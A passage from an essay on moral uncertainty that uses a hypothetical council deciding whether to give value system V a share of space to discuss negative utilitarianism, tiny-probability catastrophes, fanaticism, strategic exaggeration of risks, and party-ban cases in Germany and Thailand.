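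Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, points out that many people who use this objection are utilitarians whose own view has similar implications. Traditional utilitarians add up happiness and subtract suffering. Suppose someone could painlessly kill everyone on Earth and replace them with sentient machines whose total wellbeing would be slightly higher. Traditional utilitarianism implies that this would be right, even if Earth were already a paradise without suffering. If the replacements were so numerous that they experienced more suffering as well as more happiness, negative utilitarianism would forbid the killing, but traditional utilitarianism could still require it. Knutsson concludes that arguments of this kind are at least as persuasive against traditional utilitarianism as against negative utilitarianism.

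One answer in the online discussion *How do most utilitarians feel about replacement thought* is that replacing Earth's small population would gain almost nothing when billions of galaxies are available. Failing to leave existing beings even one galaxy would therefore be "ludicrously monomaniacal and overconfident". This gives a utilitarian with a choice of galaxies a good reason to spare the Earth. The same discussion also considers a totalitarian leader who has the technology to kill and replace people on Earth. If that leader controls only Earth, the argument doesn't help.

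Knutsson's reply shows that people can't escape conclusions like Smart's just by giving happiness the same weight as suffering, though it doesn't make Smart's weapon any more acceptable. A council of traditional utilitarians would have as much reason to fear its own theory as to fear a suffering-focused one.

Many people who give priority to suffering don't hold the strict view. Häyry (2023), in *Exit Duty Generator*, bases a revised negative utilitarianism on needs rather than pleasure and pain to avoid a duty to end all sentient life. According to Knutsson, the philosophers Gustaf Arrhenius and Krister Bykvist endorsed the objection about destroying the world. Yet the Center for Reducing Suffering notes in *Point-by-point critique of Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* that they have described themselves as "members of the negative utilitarian family".

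### How much suffering the worst outcomes contain

Worst-case arguments seem more reasonable if a few extreme outcomes account for most of the suffering we should expect. *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?*, an essay written from a suffering-focused point of view, examines whether they do. It proposes ordering all possible futures by how much suffering they contain and finding how much of the expected total comes from the worst 1, 5 or 10 percent. If the worst 1 percent accounted for more than half, for instance, we could say that extreme outcomes dominate.

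The answer depends on the shape of the probability distribution. Extreme outcomes hardly matter in a normal distribution, which arises when many independent factors add together. The essay suggests that a *lognormal* distribution is more plausible for future suffering. This shape arises when independent factors multiply, as they might if the amount of suffering depended on how well groups cooperate and on which values are powerful. A number called σ measures how spread out the distribution is, and for a lognormal distribution:

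**share of expected suffering in the worst 1 percent = Φ(σ − 2.33)**

Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, is below *x*. If σ is 2, the share is Φ(−0.33), or about 37 percent. The table also gives the share for the worst billionth of outcomes, the kind the argument against V relies on. The last row is for a *Pareto* distribution, whose extreme outcomes become rare much more slowly. The essay mentions research suggesting war deaths follow this pattern.

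| Distribution | Suffering at the edge of the worst 1 percent, compared with the median | Share in the worst 1 percent | Share in the worst billionth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal, σ = 1 | 10 times | 9 percent | 0.00003 percent |
| Lognormal, σ = 2 | 105 times | 37 percent | 0.003 percent |
| Lognormal, σ = 3 | 1,070 times | 75 percent | 0.14 percent |
| Pareto, index 1.1 | 35 times | 66 percent | 15 percent |

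Nobody has measured σ for the future. According to the essay, the worst plausible futures probably contain not much more than a million times as much suffering as the mildest. If we take a factor of a million as the gap between the mildest 1 percent and the worst 1 percent, σ is about 3. Extreme outcomes would then account for most of the expected suffering, but the worst billionth would account for only about a seven-hundredth of it. A council that accepted this model should worry a great deal about 1-in-100 disasters and very little about 1-in-a-billion ones.

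The Pareto distribution is more worrying because the worst billionth of outcomes accounts for 15 percent of the total, although the worst 1 percent accounts for less than it does in the lognormal case with σ at 3. The council can't learn from ordinary experience which distribution is right, because the two differ most in outcomes that nobody has ever seen.

The essay recommends devoting a significant fraction of resources, but not all, to the worst cases. It finds only moderate support for concentrating on extremes in how people handle other dangers. Police forces, for example, spend a lot on the worst crimes but also investigate thefts. The essay also considers several reasons why future suffering might be different, such as the possibility that someone will carry out a large-scale threat, but doesn't find them strong enough to justify a very different approach.

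There are also practical reasons to focus only partly on the worst futures. They may be bad because nobody in them can prevent suffering, so effort may do more good elsewhere. And even if extreme outcomes dominate, people may not have thought of most of them. If the council puts all its resources into preventing V's prisons, it will have none left for a disaster that nobody has imagined.

A more recent objection is that the expected total may not exist. Wilkinson's *The Unexpected Value of the Future* (2026) illustrates this with the Pasadena game, whose increasingly unlikely outcomes alternate between gains and losses. Multiplying each outcome by its probability gives 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4 and so on. Adding these in order gives about 0.69, but taking two losses after every gain gives about 0.35, and other orders can give any total. No order is uniquely correct, so the game has no expected value.

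Wilkinson argues that the real future may be similar. In his model, which he calls very speculative, civilisation spreads into clusters so far apart that a disaster in one can't affect the others. Each cluster can die out or found new ones, and life in them may be good or miserable on average. Very large totals are unlikely in this model, but their probabilities don't fall fast enough to offset their size. Weighted by probability, the possible gains therefore add up to infinity and so do the possible losses, and subtracting one infinity from the other has no definite result. Even a small credence in this model leaves the whole calculation undefined.

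If this is right, the council can't complete the third step of the argument against V in the usual way, and it can't calculate the expected value of including V either. Wilkinson thinks a stronger version of expected value theory may still be able to rank such options. But anyone who claims that the calculation obviously favours exclusion would first have to explain how to do it.

### Equal dangers on both sides

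The council may not need such advanced mathematics to resist the argument. Suppose that excluding V creates a two-in-a-billion chance of a war that ends just as badly, perhaps because the winners keep their emergency powers forever and torture suspected believers at every star. The expected loss is then 2,000 units from exclusion against 1,000 from inclusion, so the council should give V a share. The ruling therefore depends on the ratio between two probabilities that nobody can measure.

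V's supporters could also make the argument in reverse, using what Sunstein calls "miracles". A one-in-a-billion chance that V's physicians bring about a trillion units of flourishing would exactly cancel the expected loss from V's prisons.

Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, defend a reply of this kind. They discuss a story by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which an unarmed stranger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises an enormous reward from another dimension. The stranger can offset any scepticism by promising more. Hiller and Hasan argue that Pascal can discount the reward if he might receive many other rewards, just as large and just as likely, by keeping his wallet. He doesn't think of them because nobody in the alley is describing them. V's prisons may likewise seem to need special attention only because someone has described them.

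This is close to Manson's objection to the catastrophe principle, and it works best when the council has no evidence either way. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2020) gives the example of choosing between cake and ice cream. Either might lead to an infinitely good result, but it seems reasonable to give both the same chance of doing so, so the choice can depend on taste.

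The probabilities have to match very closely, though. With a trillion units at stake, a difference of 0.08 in a billion is worth 80 units, as much as the largest difference in the council's table. For the two sides to cancel, the council must have no more reason to expect a vast catastrophe from one ruling than from the other, so showing that exclusion also has dangers isn't enough.

The council can tell which ruling is more dangerous when a value system openly aims at cruelty. Suppose the founding text of a system called X requires its followers to create as much suffering as possible. The council could reasonably estimate a 1-in-10 chance that they would use a share of space to do so. Excluding X might still lead indirectly to equal suffering, but 1 in 10,000 would be a generous estimate of that chance. The council could be wrong by a factor of 100 and still know which ruling is more dangerous.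 It also wouldn't need a worst-case argument, because a 1-in-10 chance isn't tiny.

V is a harder case. Its holders want wrongdoers to suffer, so the council has more reason to expect prisons from them than from a group of musicians. But the trillion-unit loss also requires them to conquer everyone else. If territory in space is much easier to hold than to take, as MacAskill expects, V's neighbours should be able to stop them. Excluding V might make that loss more likely, because V's holders might fight for control of everything before anyone has settled, while conquest is still possible. The council can infer from V's doctrine that ordinary prisons are likely if V gets a share, but not which ruling is more likely to lead to prisons at every star.

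### Three ways to respond, all unattractive

Beckstead and Thomas show why a member would find it hard to defend simply ignoring a one-in-a-billion chance. In their main example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years but works only 99.9 percent of the time. Each further exchange multiplies the years by ten and reduces the chance by another 0.1 percent. Every exchange looks good, but after 50,000 of them, the ticket is for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years and has less than a 1-in-10²¹ chance of working, so the person almost certainly dies at once.

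The council can build a similar sequence with suffering. It starts with the certainty that one prisoner will be tortured for a year. The next prospect is a 99.9 percent chance that ten prisoners will be tortured for a year, and each later one involves ten times as many prisoners, with the probability cut by a further 0.1 percent. Each prospect seems worse than the one before. After about 20,700 steps, the chance that anyone will be tortured is one in a billion. If every step makes things worse, this last prospect is worse than the certain torture of one person.

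Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory for comparing uncertain prospects must have at least one of three features:

- **Recklessness.** A tiny chance of a sufficiently vast loss is worse than a large loss that is certain, however tiny the chance is. The same applies to gains.
- **Timidity.** At some point in the sequence, a very small reduction in the probability makes up for any increase in the number of victims, even from a thousand to a trillion trillion.
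- **Non-transitivity.** Each prospect is worse than the one before, but the last isn't worse than the first.

The worst-case argument relies on recklessness, which philosophers also call *fanaticism*. Recklessness can lead to terrible decisions when people apply it to gains. In a dialogue in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022), Satan offers Pascal a coin toss. Heads means bliss on an enormous number of new planets, and tails means fifty years of excruciating pain for everyone on Earth. The chance of heads is absurdly small, but Satan can always add more planets, so Pascal accepts and humanity suffers. Satan then succeeds with the same offer on other worlds.

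A reckless council would also become obsessed with infinity. If someone suggested that V's prisons might last forever, any nonzero chance of this would outweigh every finite consideration. Strong enough evidence that a finite loss won't happen could change the council's mind, but with an infinite loss it would need complete certainty.

Recklessness also conflicts with the very plausible principle that a gamble can't be worse than every one of its possible results. A sentence of torture might have a 1/2 chance of lasting two years, a 1/4 chance of four, a 1/8 chance of eight, and so on without end. Each possibility adds one year to the expected length, which is therefore infinite. Someone who minimises expected torture would accept a certain million years to avoid this gamble. Yet any sentence the gamble produces will be finite, so by this reasoning the gamble is worse than all of its possible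 results.

Timidity and non-transitivity also have serious drawbacks. Without transitivity, the council would find it hard to rank its options at all, and Beckstead and Thomas aren't inclined to give it up. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* argues that people should accept recklessness because the alternatives are worse. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* replies that some of the arguments for recklessness work only against crude versions of the moderate view, and that others create difficulties for reckless people as well.

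Tarsney's *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* (2026) takes a position between these, arguing that rationality permits a range of attitudes to extreme risks and rules out only the most sweeping forms of recklessness and its opposite. If so, a member who gives some weight to remote catastrophes and one who gives them very little may both be reasonable. They still have to agree on a ruling, and the council could limit the influence of tiny probabilities in several ways.

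### Ignoring tiny probabilities

The simplest way to handle tiny probabilities is to treat any below some cut-off as zero, as Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in the eighteenth century. The cut-off would have to be quite low, because people routinely prevent or insure against risks of one in a million, as Lewis (2023) points out in "Most\* small probabilities aren't pascalian". With a cut-off of one in ten million, the council could dismiss the argument against V.

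But people can make almost any danger fall below a cut-off by describing it in enough detail. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that V will build a vast prison, and it is equally likely to build it in any of 100,000 star systems. The chance of a prison in any particular system is one in ten million, so the council could ignore each possibility in turn and conclude that there was no danger.

Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version called *tail discounting*. The council would rank the outcomes from worst to best instead of judging each one separately. It would set aside the worst outcomes until their combined probability reached the cut-off, do the same with the best, and use both groups only to break ties. All the possible prisons would then count together as a 1 percent danger.

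Tail discounting still gives strange results near the cut-off. A chance just below the cut-off that 10⁸⁰ people will be tortured would count as no worse than a chance just above it that one person will have a bad hour. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Wilkinson's defence adds that, in practice, decision-makers would sometimes need impossibly precise estimates to know which side of the cut-off they were on. Kosonen also shows that people who ignore small probabilities may be open to a *money pump*, a series of offers that each seem acceptable but together guarantee a loss.

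*Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney 2023) raises a problem that affects real decisions more often. People usually change the probability of something that might happen anyway, as a voter slightly changes a candidate's chance of winning. They rarely choose between safety and a tiny chance of disaster. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of a trillion-unit catastrophe if the council excludes V, and a chance of 10 percent plus one in a billion if it includes V. Including V then adds 1,000 units of expected harm, and the council can't use the cut-off for tiny probabilities to ignore them, because neither probability is tiny.

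### Limiting how bad an outcome can be

The council could limit values instead of probabilities. If no outcome could be worse than some fixed floor, opponents of V couldn't keep increasing the stakes. The floor could be very low. As long as the greatest possible loss is under 80 billion units, a one-in-a-billion chance of it counts for less than the 80 units at stake in the table.

Capping the possible loss makes further suffering count for very little near the cap. Suppose the greatest possible loss is 10,000 units and existing prisons already account for 9,999. Building a trillion more prisons could then add at most 1 unit, so a council might approve them in exchange for two units of music. Beckstead and Thomas find this diminishing weight even less plausible for suffering than for happiness. People can get bored of good things, but there seems little reason for each new victim to matter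 less because others are already suffering.

How much V's prisoners mattered would also depend on events unrelated to V. If the council learned that an ancient civilisation in an unreachable galaxy had tortured enormous numbers of people, it would have to judge the world already closer to the floor, and V's cruelty would count for less. Kosonen shows that bounded value, combined with a moral theory that adds up everyone's wellbeing, can even favour a prospect that is better for nobody and worse for some people.

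Some suffering-focused views set no limit on how bad suffering can be. People who hold these views have the more basic objection that a council introducing a floor would be rejecting part of their moral theory, not just correcting how they handle risk.

### Requiring plausible evidence

The third option is to ask how good the evidence for a danger is before asking how bad the danger would be. *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle* (Hopster 2021) defends this order. Precautionary rules often require less evidence when the possible harm is greater. Without a limit, people could use these rules to justify any precaution by imagining a big enough disaster. Hopster therefore requires every danger to meet a minimum standard of plausibility first, so extremely weak evidence can't justify precaution, no matter how vast the harm would be.

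Hopster's example is the fear that 5G telephone networks damage people's health. Billions of people might be affected, but the fear has no credible scientific basis, so the number of people doesn't matter. For a technology that would cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight, people would first have to check whether there are good grounds for fearing a catastrophe. If there are, even limited evidence should be enough to hold the technology back.

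Hopster's requirement suits the council better than a numerical cut-off. Ordinary prisons and a war over exclusion would both meet it, as they met Resnik's test of credibility. But there is no evidence that V's holders want a prison at every star, or that they could defeat the rest of humanity. The one-in-a-billion figure in the worst-case argument came from someone being unable to rule the conquest out, and the requirement excludes such dangers. If V's leaders began building a fleet large enough to threaten everyone, the council would have to reconsider.

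The standard also has a drawback, because a small piece of new evidence could move a vast danger from being ignored to deciding the ruling. Hopster accepts that the boundary is vague and disputed, but points to clear cases on either side of it. Evidence standards also don't resolve the trilemma, because some tiny probabilities are very well supported. If the council had to decide whether to allow a fair lottery in which one ticket in a billion would cause a trillion people to be tortured, it would know the odds exactly and would still have to choose between recklessness and timidity. Nobody has evidence like that in V's case.

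### The stronger suffering-focused case

People who work on preventing vast suffering mostly don't rely on one-in-a-billion chances. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible* argues that the probability isn't small enough to ignore. Suffering on an astronomical scale could come about in many separate ways, including factory farming spread across space, permanent dictatorship, and digital minds that nobody recognises as conscious. Ruling one out wouldn't rule out the others. If there were 10,000 independent ways, each with a one-in-a-million chance, the chance of at least one happening would be about 1 percent.

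The causes are also familiar, since people have tortured each other deliberately and caused suffering through indifference while pursuing something else. New technology could make both easier, and a much larger population would mean many more victims even if only a tiny fraction of people suffered. The organisation asks for such risks to have a proportional place in planning, not to override every other moral concern.

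The case doesn't depend on negative utilitarianism either. The Center on Long-Term Risk lists several other views that support it, including one on which creating a miserable life is bad but creating a happy one is at best neutral. Many people who value happiness highly also think preventing extreme suffering is important, even if they disagree about what makes life good. The guide acknowledges that the very worst outcomes seem much less likely than human extinction, and that people who expect a very good future may therefore have other priorities.

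This argument is much harder to dismiss than the one against V. A 1 percent chance of losing 100,000 units has an expected loss of 1,000 units, the same as a one-in-a-billion chance of losing a trillion. But no sensible cut-off would exclude a 1 percent chance, a loss of 100,000 is far smaller than the 80 billion at which the floor could stop mattering, and there is historical evidence for the causes of such a catastrophe. A member who accepts these figures should give the danger a great deal of weight, and would not be reckless in doing so.

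They don't settle what to do about V, however, because most of the danger would exist whatever the council decided. The choice depends on how much each ruling changes that danger. If excluding V would reduce the chance of the catastrophe from 1 percent to 0.9 percent, exclusion would save 100 units, more than the largest difference in the table. If a war over exclusion would raise the chance to 1.1 percent, exclusion would lose 100 units.

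The Center on Long-Term Risk's recommendations include stable political institutions that make compromise easier, and norms against risking large-scale suffering. Excluding a tenth of humanity could weaken those institutions, while giving V unrestricted territory would violate the norms. A member mainly concerned with suffering might therefore prefer to give V a small share with an enforceable ban on torture, rather than exclude it or give it the full share, provided the ban would work.

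## Guarding against exaggerated claims of catastrophe

The council has treated the figures in its table as given, but in practice it would get most of them from people who care which treaty it chooses. V's opponents could use *strategic catastrophizing*, which means overstating the catastrophe that a rival's values might cause in order to have those values excluded. V's supporters could likewise overstate what a refusal would destroy.

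### Why exaggeration pays

Under maximin, exclusion wins because its worst score is -50 and the small share's is -60. If V's supporters persuade the council that a refusal would cause a slightly worse war, scoring -61, the small share wins. V's opponents can then reverse the result by claiming that even a small share would lead to prisons scoring -62. Neither side has to show that its predicted catastrophe is likely, so the council adopts the treaty favored by whichever side was last to describe a worse one believably.

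Minimax regret is less sensitive. The small share has the smallest maximum regret as long as one unit on the suffering-focused theory counts as 0.8 to 8 units of flourishing. Suppose the true rate is 1. The table shows each option's largest regret when one or both sides multiply their stakes.

| Claims | Exclude V | Small share | Full share | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides honest | 80 | 40 | 50 | Small share |
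| Suffering overstated 9 times | 80 | 90 | 450 | Exclusion |
| Flourishing overstated 1.3 times | 104 | 52 | 50 | Full share |
| Both overstated 100 times | 8,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 | Small share |

Advocates of the suffering-focused theory have to overstate their stakes more than eightfold to win exclusion, while advocates of the flourishing theory can win a full share by overstating theirs by just over a quarter. This difference may be less unfair to the first group than it looks, because an eightfold exaggeration could be just as easy to get away with. Hardly anyone could tell whether a forecast of 10¹⁷ prisoners should have been 10¹⁶.

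If both sides exaggerate equally, the council reaches the same treaty as it would if both were honest. But neither side can safely stop first, because it may lose if the other keeps exaggerating.

Averaging across theories doesn't solve this. If the council has equal confidence in both theories, the small and full shares tie, and any exaggeration by either side breaks the tie. Overstating the suffering-focused stakes more than fourfold leads the council to exclude V.

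In the 1970s, the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that voting rules have a similar weakness. If a rule doesn't involve chance, can produce three or more outcomes, and lets voters rank them in any order, then either one voter dictates the result or somebody can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences. The council can reduce the benefit of exaggerating, but it shouldn't expect a formula to make everyone honest.

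### Lies, sincere alarm and polarisation

Inflated claims can be sincere. A rival leader might publicly predict billions of victims while privately expecting a few prisons, but a dissenter who escaped from V's courts might make the same prediction and believe it.

Sincere alarm can also spread far beyond the evidence for it. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) describes a self-reinforcing process in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it. Suppose a council member reads a pamphlet about V's prisons and mentions it in a speech. A second member, who knows little about V, treats the speech as evidence and repeats the claim. A third has now heard it from two colleagues, although both got it from the same pamphlet. Nobody in this *informational cascade* is dishonest or even unreasonable, since people who know little about a subject often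 do well to rely on others.

A fourth member may doubt the pamphlet but say nothing, for fear of seeming indifferent to torture. A *reputational cascade* occurs when enough people adjust what they say to win approval or avoid blame. An *availability cascade* combines the two. Kuran and Sunstein call people who try to start one *availability entrepreneurs*, and note that their motives may be selfish, altruistic or both.

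Kuran and Sunstein count the American panic over Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples, among the costly errors. Many parents stopped buying apples in 1989, after a television programme reported that Alar might give children cancer. But Kuran and Sunstein also say such campaigns often do good by drawing attention to neglected problems, and their list of cascades includes both McCarthyism and the struggle for black civil rights. The council therefore can't tell from how a fear spread whether it is justified.

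*Group polarisation* is the tendency of like-minded people to become more extreme after talking to each other. In 1969, the psychologists Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni reported that French students who already liked President de Gaulle liked him more after a group discussion about him. Sunstein (2005), in *Precautions against What?*, lists polarisation and cascades among the reasons groups and nations fear different risks. If V's opponents prepare their estimates together, they could end up with figures ten times too high without anyone lying.

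These causes need different remedies. A fine may deter a liar but not someone who is sure of being right. To limit cascades and polarisation, the council could collect private written estimates before any discussion and ask for the source of each, so that ten reports based on one pamphlet count as one. Kuran and Sunstein propose a public database of scientific evidence and better protection for civil servants against sudden public demands. But protected officials can also ignore the public when it is right, and V's enemies would have good reason to seek jobs maintaining the database.

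### Precaution as a weapon against rivals

Sunstein remarks that European farmers invoke precaution to stifle American competitors, who are much more likely to grow genetically modified crops. The farmers may also be worried about the crops, but they would profit from a ban even if the crops were harmless, just as V's neighbours would gain territory from an exclusion even if V would never have built a prison.

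He also suspects that the precautionary principle itself spread partly through a cascade. Once many treaties included it, a government that rejected it risked looking careless about the environment. A council member who asks for better evidence about V could look careless in the same way.

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde give a more general account of such pressure in *Security* (1998), the main statement of *securitization theory*. A political leader securitizes an issue by presenting it as a threat to the survival of something that people value, such as a nation or a faith. If the audience believes this, it will accept emergency measures that it would normally reject. Once members see V as a threat to everyone's survival, they stop asking how many star systems it should have, and anyone who suggests 1 percent sounds like a traitor. V's leaders can do the same by telling their followers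 that a refusal would mean the end of their people.

Securitization theory explains how people come to accept something as a threat, not whether the threat is real. Wæver generally preferred to return issues treated as emergencies to ordinary politics. The political scientist Rita Floyd argues that emergency treatment can be just if the threat is real and the response is proportionate, so the council still has to check the evidence.

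### Party bans in Germany and Thailand

Courts have to check evidence of this kind when a government tries to ban a political party. They must judge what the party would do with power it may not yet have, and the people who want the ban are often the party's rivals.

In Germany, the federal government or either chamber of parliament can apply for a ban on a political party, but only the Federal Constitutional Court can impose one. In 2013, the chamber that represents the states applied to ban the National Democratic Party (NPD), a small far-right party. The court's summary of its 2017 judgment, *No prohibition of the National Democratic Party of Germany* (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2017), says the NPD wanted an authoritarian state for an ethnically defined people and was working systematically to get one. But the court refused the ban because it saw no indication that the party would succeed.

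*Germany's New Militant Democracy Regime* (2018) calls this requirement the "potentiality" criterion. The court didn't apply it when it banned the Communist Party in 1956. Under the newer test, accusers must prove that a group's aims are terrible and also provide concrete evidence that the group might achieve them.

*A Vote of Confidence for the German Democratic Order* (Theil, 2017) explains that an earlier application to ban the NPD, in 2001, failed mainly because domestic intelligence had informants in the party's upper ranks. Their seniority made it hard to separate the party's own conduct from the state's influence. The court's *Headnotes to the Judgment of the Second Senate of 17 January 2017* (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2017) therefore treat freedom from state interference as indispensable in such cases, and describe a ban as democracy's "sharpest weapon, albeit a double-edged one".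 The council needs a similar rule, because V's enemies could join V and publish sermons calling for violence in its name.

Waiting for evidence that a group might succeed can also mean acting too late. The International Auschwitz Committee called the judgment "blind to reality" in the title of its statement *NPD prohibition procedure* (IAC, 2017). The Nazis won only 2.6 percent of the vote in 1928, and Hitler became chancellor less than five years later. Germany has since amended its constitution to allow a milder measure, cutting off a party's state funding, without evidence that the party might succeed. In 2024, the same court imposed this measure on the NPD, by then called Die Heimat, for six years.

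Thailand's Constitutional Court dissolved a far more successful party, Move Forward, in August 2024. Move Forward had won the most seats in the 2023 election, but senators chosen under the former military government blocked its leader from becoming prime minister. The party had campaigned to soften the law against insulting the monarchy, which carries up to 15 years in prison per offence. The court ruled that this campaign was an attempt to overthrow the constitutional monarchy, and barred the party's executives from politics for ten years. Critics said the ruling protected the military and royalist establishment from a party it couldn't beat at the polls. The court treated a proposal to change a law as an attack on the state, though some royalists may sincerely have thought the monarchy was in danger.

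The potentiality criterion alone wouldn't have saved Move Forward, which had just shown that it could win. A court also needs a strict test of whether the party's aims are really hostile to democracy. The council likewise needs to consider both whether V is powerful enough to be dangerous and whether its doctrine is cruel. Otherwise it will exclude successful groups with harmless aims, or tiny sects with cruel doctrines they could never act on.

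### The German debate about the AfD

Germany is now arguing about a party much stronger than the NPD. In May 2025, the domestic intelligence agency classified the whole of Alternative for Germany (AfD) as a confirmed right-wing extremist organisation. The party sued, and a court in Cologne largely granted its request for interim relief in February 2026. The main hearing is due to begin on 10 March 2027, according to Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Bei der IMK steht ein blauer Elefant im Raum* (2026).

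The AfD won the state election in Saxony-Anhalt in September 2026, which renewed calls for a ban. Nobody had applied for one by early December. Social Democrats, Greens and the Left want to start preparing a case, but most Christian Democrats are sceptical, and their interior ministers would rather wait for the Cologne ruling. The federal and state interior ministers ended their conference on 4 December without agreeing on further steps, as Knauth (2026) reports in *Hamburg*. The state premiers meet on 10 December, and *Schnieder will Bund-Länder-Arbeitsgruppe zu AfD-Verbot* (2026) describes new moves towards examining a ban ahead of that meeting.

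Specialists disagree about whether an application would succeed. Abendzeitung's *Gutachten* (2026) reports that a group of experts thought the chances were good after studying the party's programmes, parliamentary motions and officials' statements. Hans-Jürgen Papier, a former president of the Constitutional Court, sees no chance and considers the attempt unwise, according to n-tv's *Ex-Verfassungsgerichtspräsident fordert Ende der AfD-Verbotsdebatte* (2026).

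Both sides also have political reasons for what they say. Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Nervosität vor Landtagswahlen* (2026) noted before the election that some parties were fighting for survival in Saxony-Anhalt as talk of banning the AfD returned. The AfD benefits if voters think its rivals are panicking, and Möller (2026) presents the calls for a ban as panic in *Maßstäbe für ein AfD-Verbot*. But self-interest doesn't fully explain the parties' positions, since the Christian Democrats also compete with the AfD and mostly oppose starting a case now.

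The potentiality criterion makes bans hard to time. A court can't ban a party while it is too weak to succeed, and once it is strong, a ban would deprive millions of voters of their party and look like an attempt to remove a competitor. V's holders are a tenth of humanity, so they may already be too strong for the council to exclude without similar problems.

German officials have prepared for an AfD interior minister without banning anyone. The interior ministers' conference dropped its unanimity rule, so 13 of the 16 states can now make a decision. The Bundestag also passed a bill that allows limits on intelligence cooperation with a state if there is factual evidence that sharing would seriously harm vital security interests. These measures address a specific danger, so supporters have less need to claim that democracy is about to end.

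### Asking for the opposite catastrophe

The council could ask anyone who alleges that including V would cause a catastrophe to describe an equally large one that excluding it would cause, such as a security service that tortures suspected believers at every star. If the evidence for both is equally strong, increasing the number of victims in the first scenario doesn't strengthen the case for excluding V, because someone can do the same with the second.

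However, a group can abuse this safeguard by inventing opposite scenarios until members give up on knowing anything. An internal tobacco industry memo from 1969 stated, "Doubt is our product." V's lawyers could likewise create doubt by answering each document about V's courts with a frightening story about the council's police.

If members merely counted scenarios, they would miss a true warning. Even for X, the value system whose founding text calls for as much suffering as possible, someone can describe an opposite scenario in which excluding it causes a catastrophe, but that scenario is far less likely. The council should use the opposite scenario to find overlooked dangers, and then compare the evidence for each.

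### Requiring a causal path

An accuser could also be required to explain, step by step, how giving V a share would lead to the catastrophe. V's holders would have to settle their territory, set up courts that read the doctrine literally, build the prisons and keep outsiders from intervening. If each of these four steps has an 80 percent chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all four is 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent. Members can then look for evidence about each step, as the German court did when it asked whether the NPD could succeed.

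An accuser who tells stories well could make a disaster easier to believe by adding vivid details, even though those details make it less probable. In 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked some professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. They asked others about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a suspension. The second group gave higher probabilities, although both events together can't be more likely than the suspension alone.

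V's defenders could instead demand that the path to disaster be split into more and more steps. If there are twelve steps and members still give each one 80 percent, the danger appears to fall to about 7 percent, even though nothing about V has changed. The council should check the result against other evidence and add the chances of other routes to the same disaster.

People sometimes discover a danger long before they can explain it. In 1847, the physician Ignaz Semmelweis had doctors at a Vienna maternity clinic wash their hands in a chlorine solution. The death rate among mothers fell from about 11 percent in 1846 to just over 1 percent in 1848. Scientists didn't yet understand germs, so he couldn't use them to explain the drop, and many doctors rejected his conclusion. The council should accept a well-documented pattern of harm as evidence even when no one can explain the mechanism.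 If people keep disappearing in every town that V governs, the council has grounds for alarm even if no one has found a prison.

### Limiting each theory's influence

Normalisation rescales each theory's scores, so multiplying every score on one theory by nine has no effect. Exaggerating only some of the scores doesn't help much either. If the council normalises by range, exclusion and the full share each have a regret of 1 as long as the two theories still rank them at opposite ends, and no other option can have a higher regret.

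V's opponents could still change the outcome in their favor by adding a hopeless proposal, just as V's supporters could. Suppose they propose that everyone abandon space and destroy all cultural archives, which scores -700 on flourishing and -60 on the suffering-focused theory. The flourishing range grows from 80 to 800, so exclusion's regret drops from 1 to 0.1. The small share's largest regret is 0.2, because it still falls short of the best option by a fifth of the range on the suffering-focused theory, so exclusion wins.

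Normalisation also understates the stakes of a theory when they really are enormous. If one suffering-focused unit were worth 1,000 units of flourishing, the small share could be a mistake of 10,000 units and exclusion a mistake of only 80, but the council would still choose the small share.

Another way to limit influence is for each member to name a percentage for V and for the council to adopt the median. Gibbard and Satterthwaite's result doesn't apply if every member likes a treaty less the further its percentage is from their favourite. Someone who wants 1 percent then gains nothing by demanding zero, because that can only leave the median unchanged or move it further from 1. But members can still spread frightening stories to change what others want, and someone with good evidence of a vast danger has only one vote.

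### Keeping heirs from judging

If the council excludes V and divides its tenth among the other groups in proportion to their shares, each of those shares grows by a ninth. A group with 9 percent of the stars would then have 10 percent. Nine-tenths of humanity would therefore gain from excluding V, and if everyone who would gain were barred from judging the case, only V's holders would be left to judge it.

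The council could put the forfeited stars in a trust that nobody may settle. That would remove the usual motive to exaggerate, but people who think settling space is itself a catastrophe would then gain from every exclusion. Alternatively, the council could choose judges whose values are so easily satisfied that they would gain almost nothing from a ninth more territory. Ambitious groups would then have a reason to pretend their needs were modest.

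Under a strict ban on heirs, V's leaders could also disqualify their best-informed critics by naming them as beneficiaries of any forfeited territory. V's neighbours have the most to gain, but they may also have seen its courts at work. The council should therefore let interested groups give evidence and question witnesses, but not vote on the verdict.

### Making accusers bear a cost

Finally, the council could require accusers to stake some of their own territory on their claims. Suppose a group would gain 1 percent of the stars from V's exclusion, and investigators would expose a false claim half the time, whether or not the council excluded V. The group expects to lose by lying only if it stakes more than 2 percent of the stars, assuming it keeps its gain even if the lie is exposed.

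If V is excluded and never gets any star systems, nobody will find out whether it would have filled them with prisons. The council can therefore penalize accusers only for claims that someone can check, such as how many courts V runs or whether a quoted sermon is real. An accuser could respond by keeping these accurate and exaggerating everything else.

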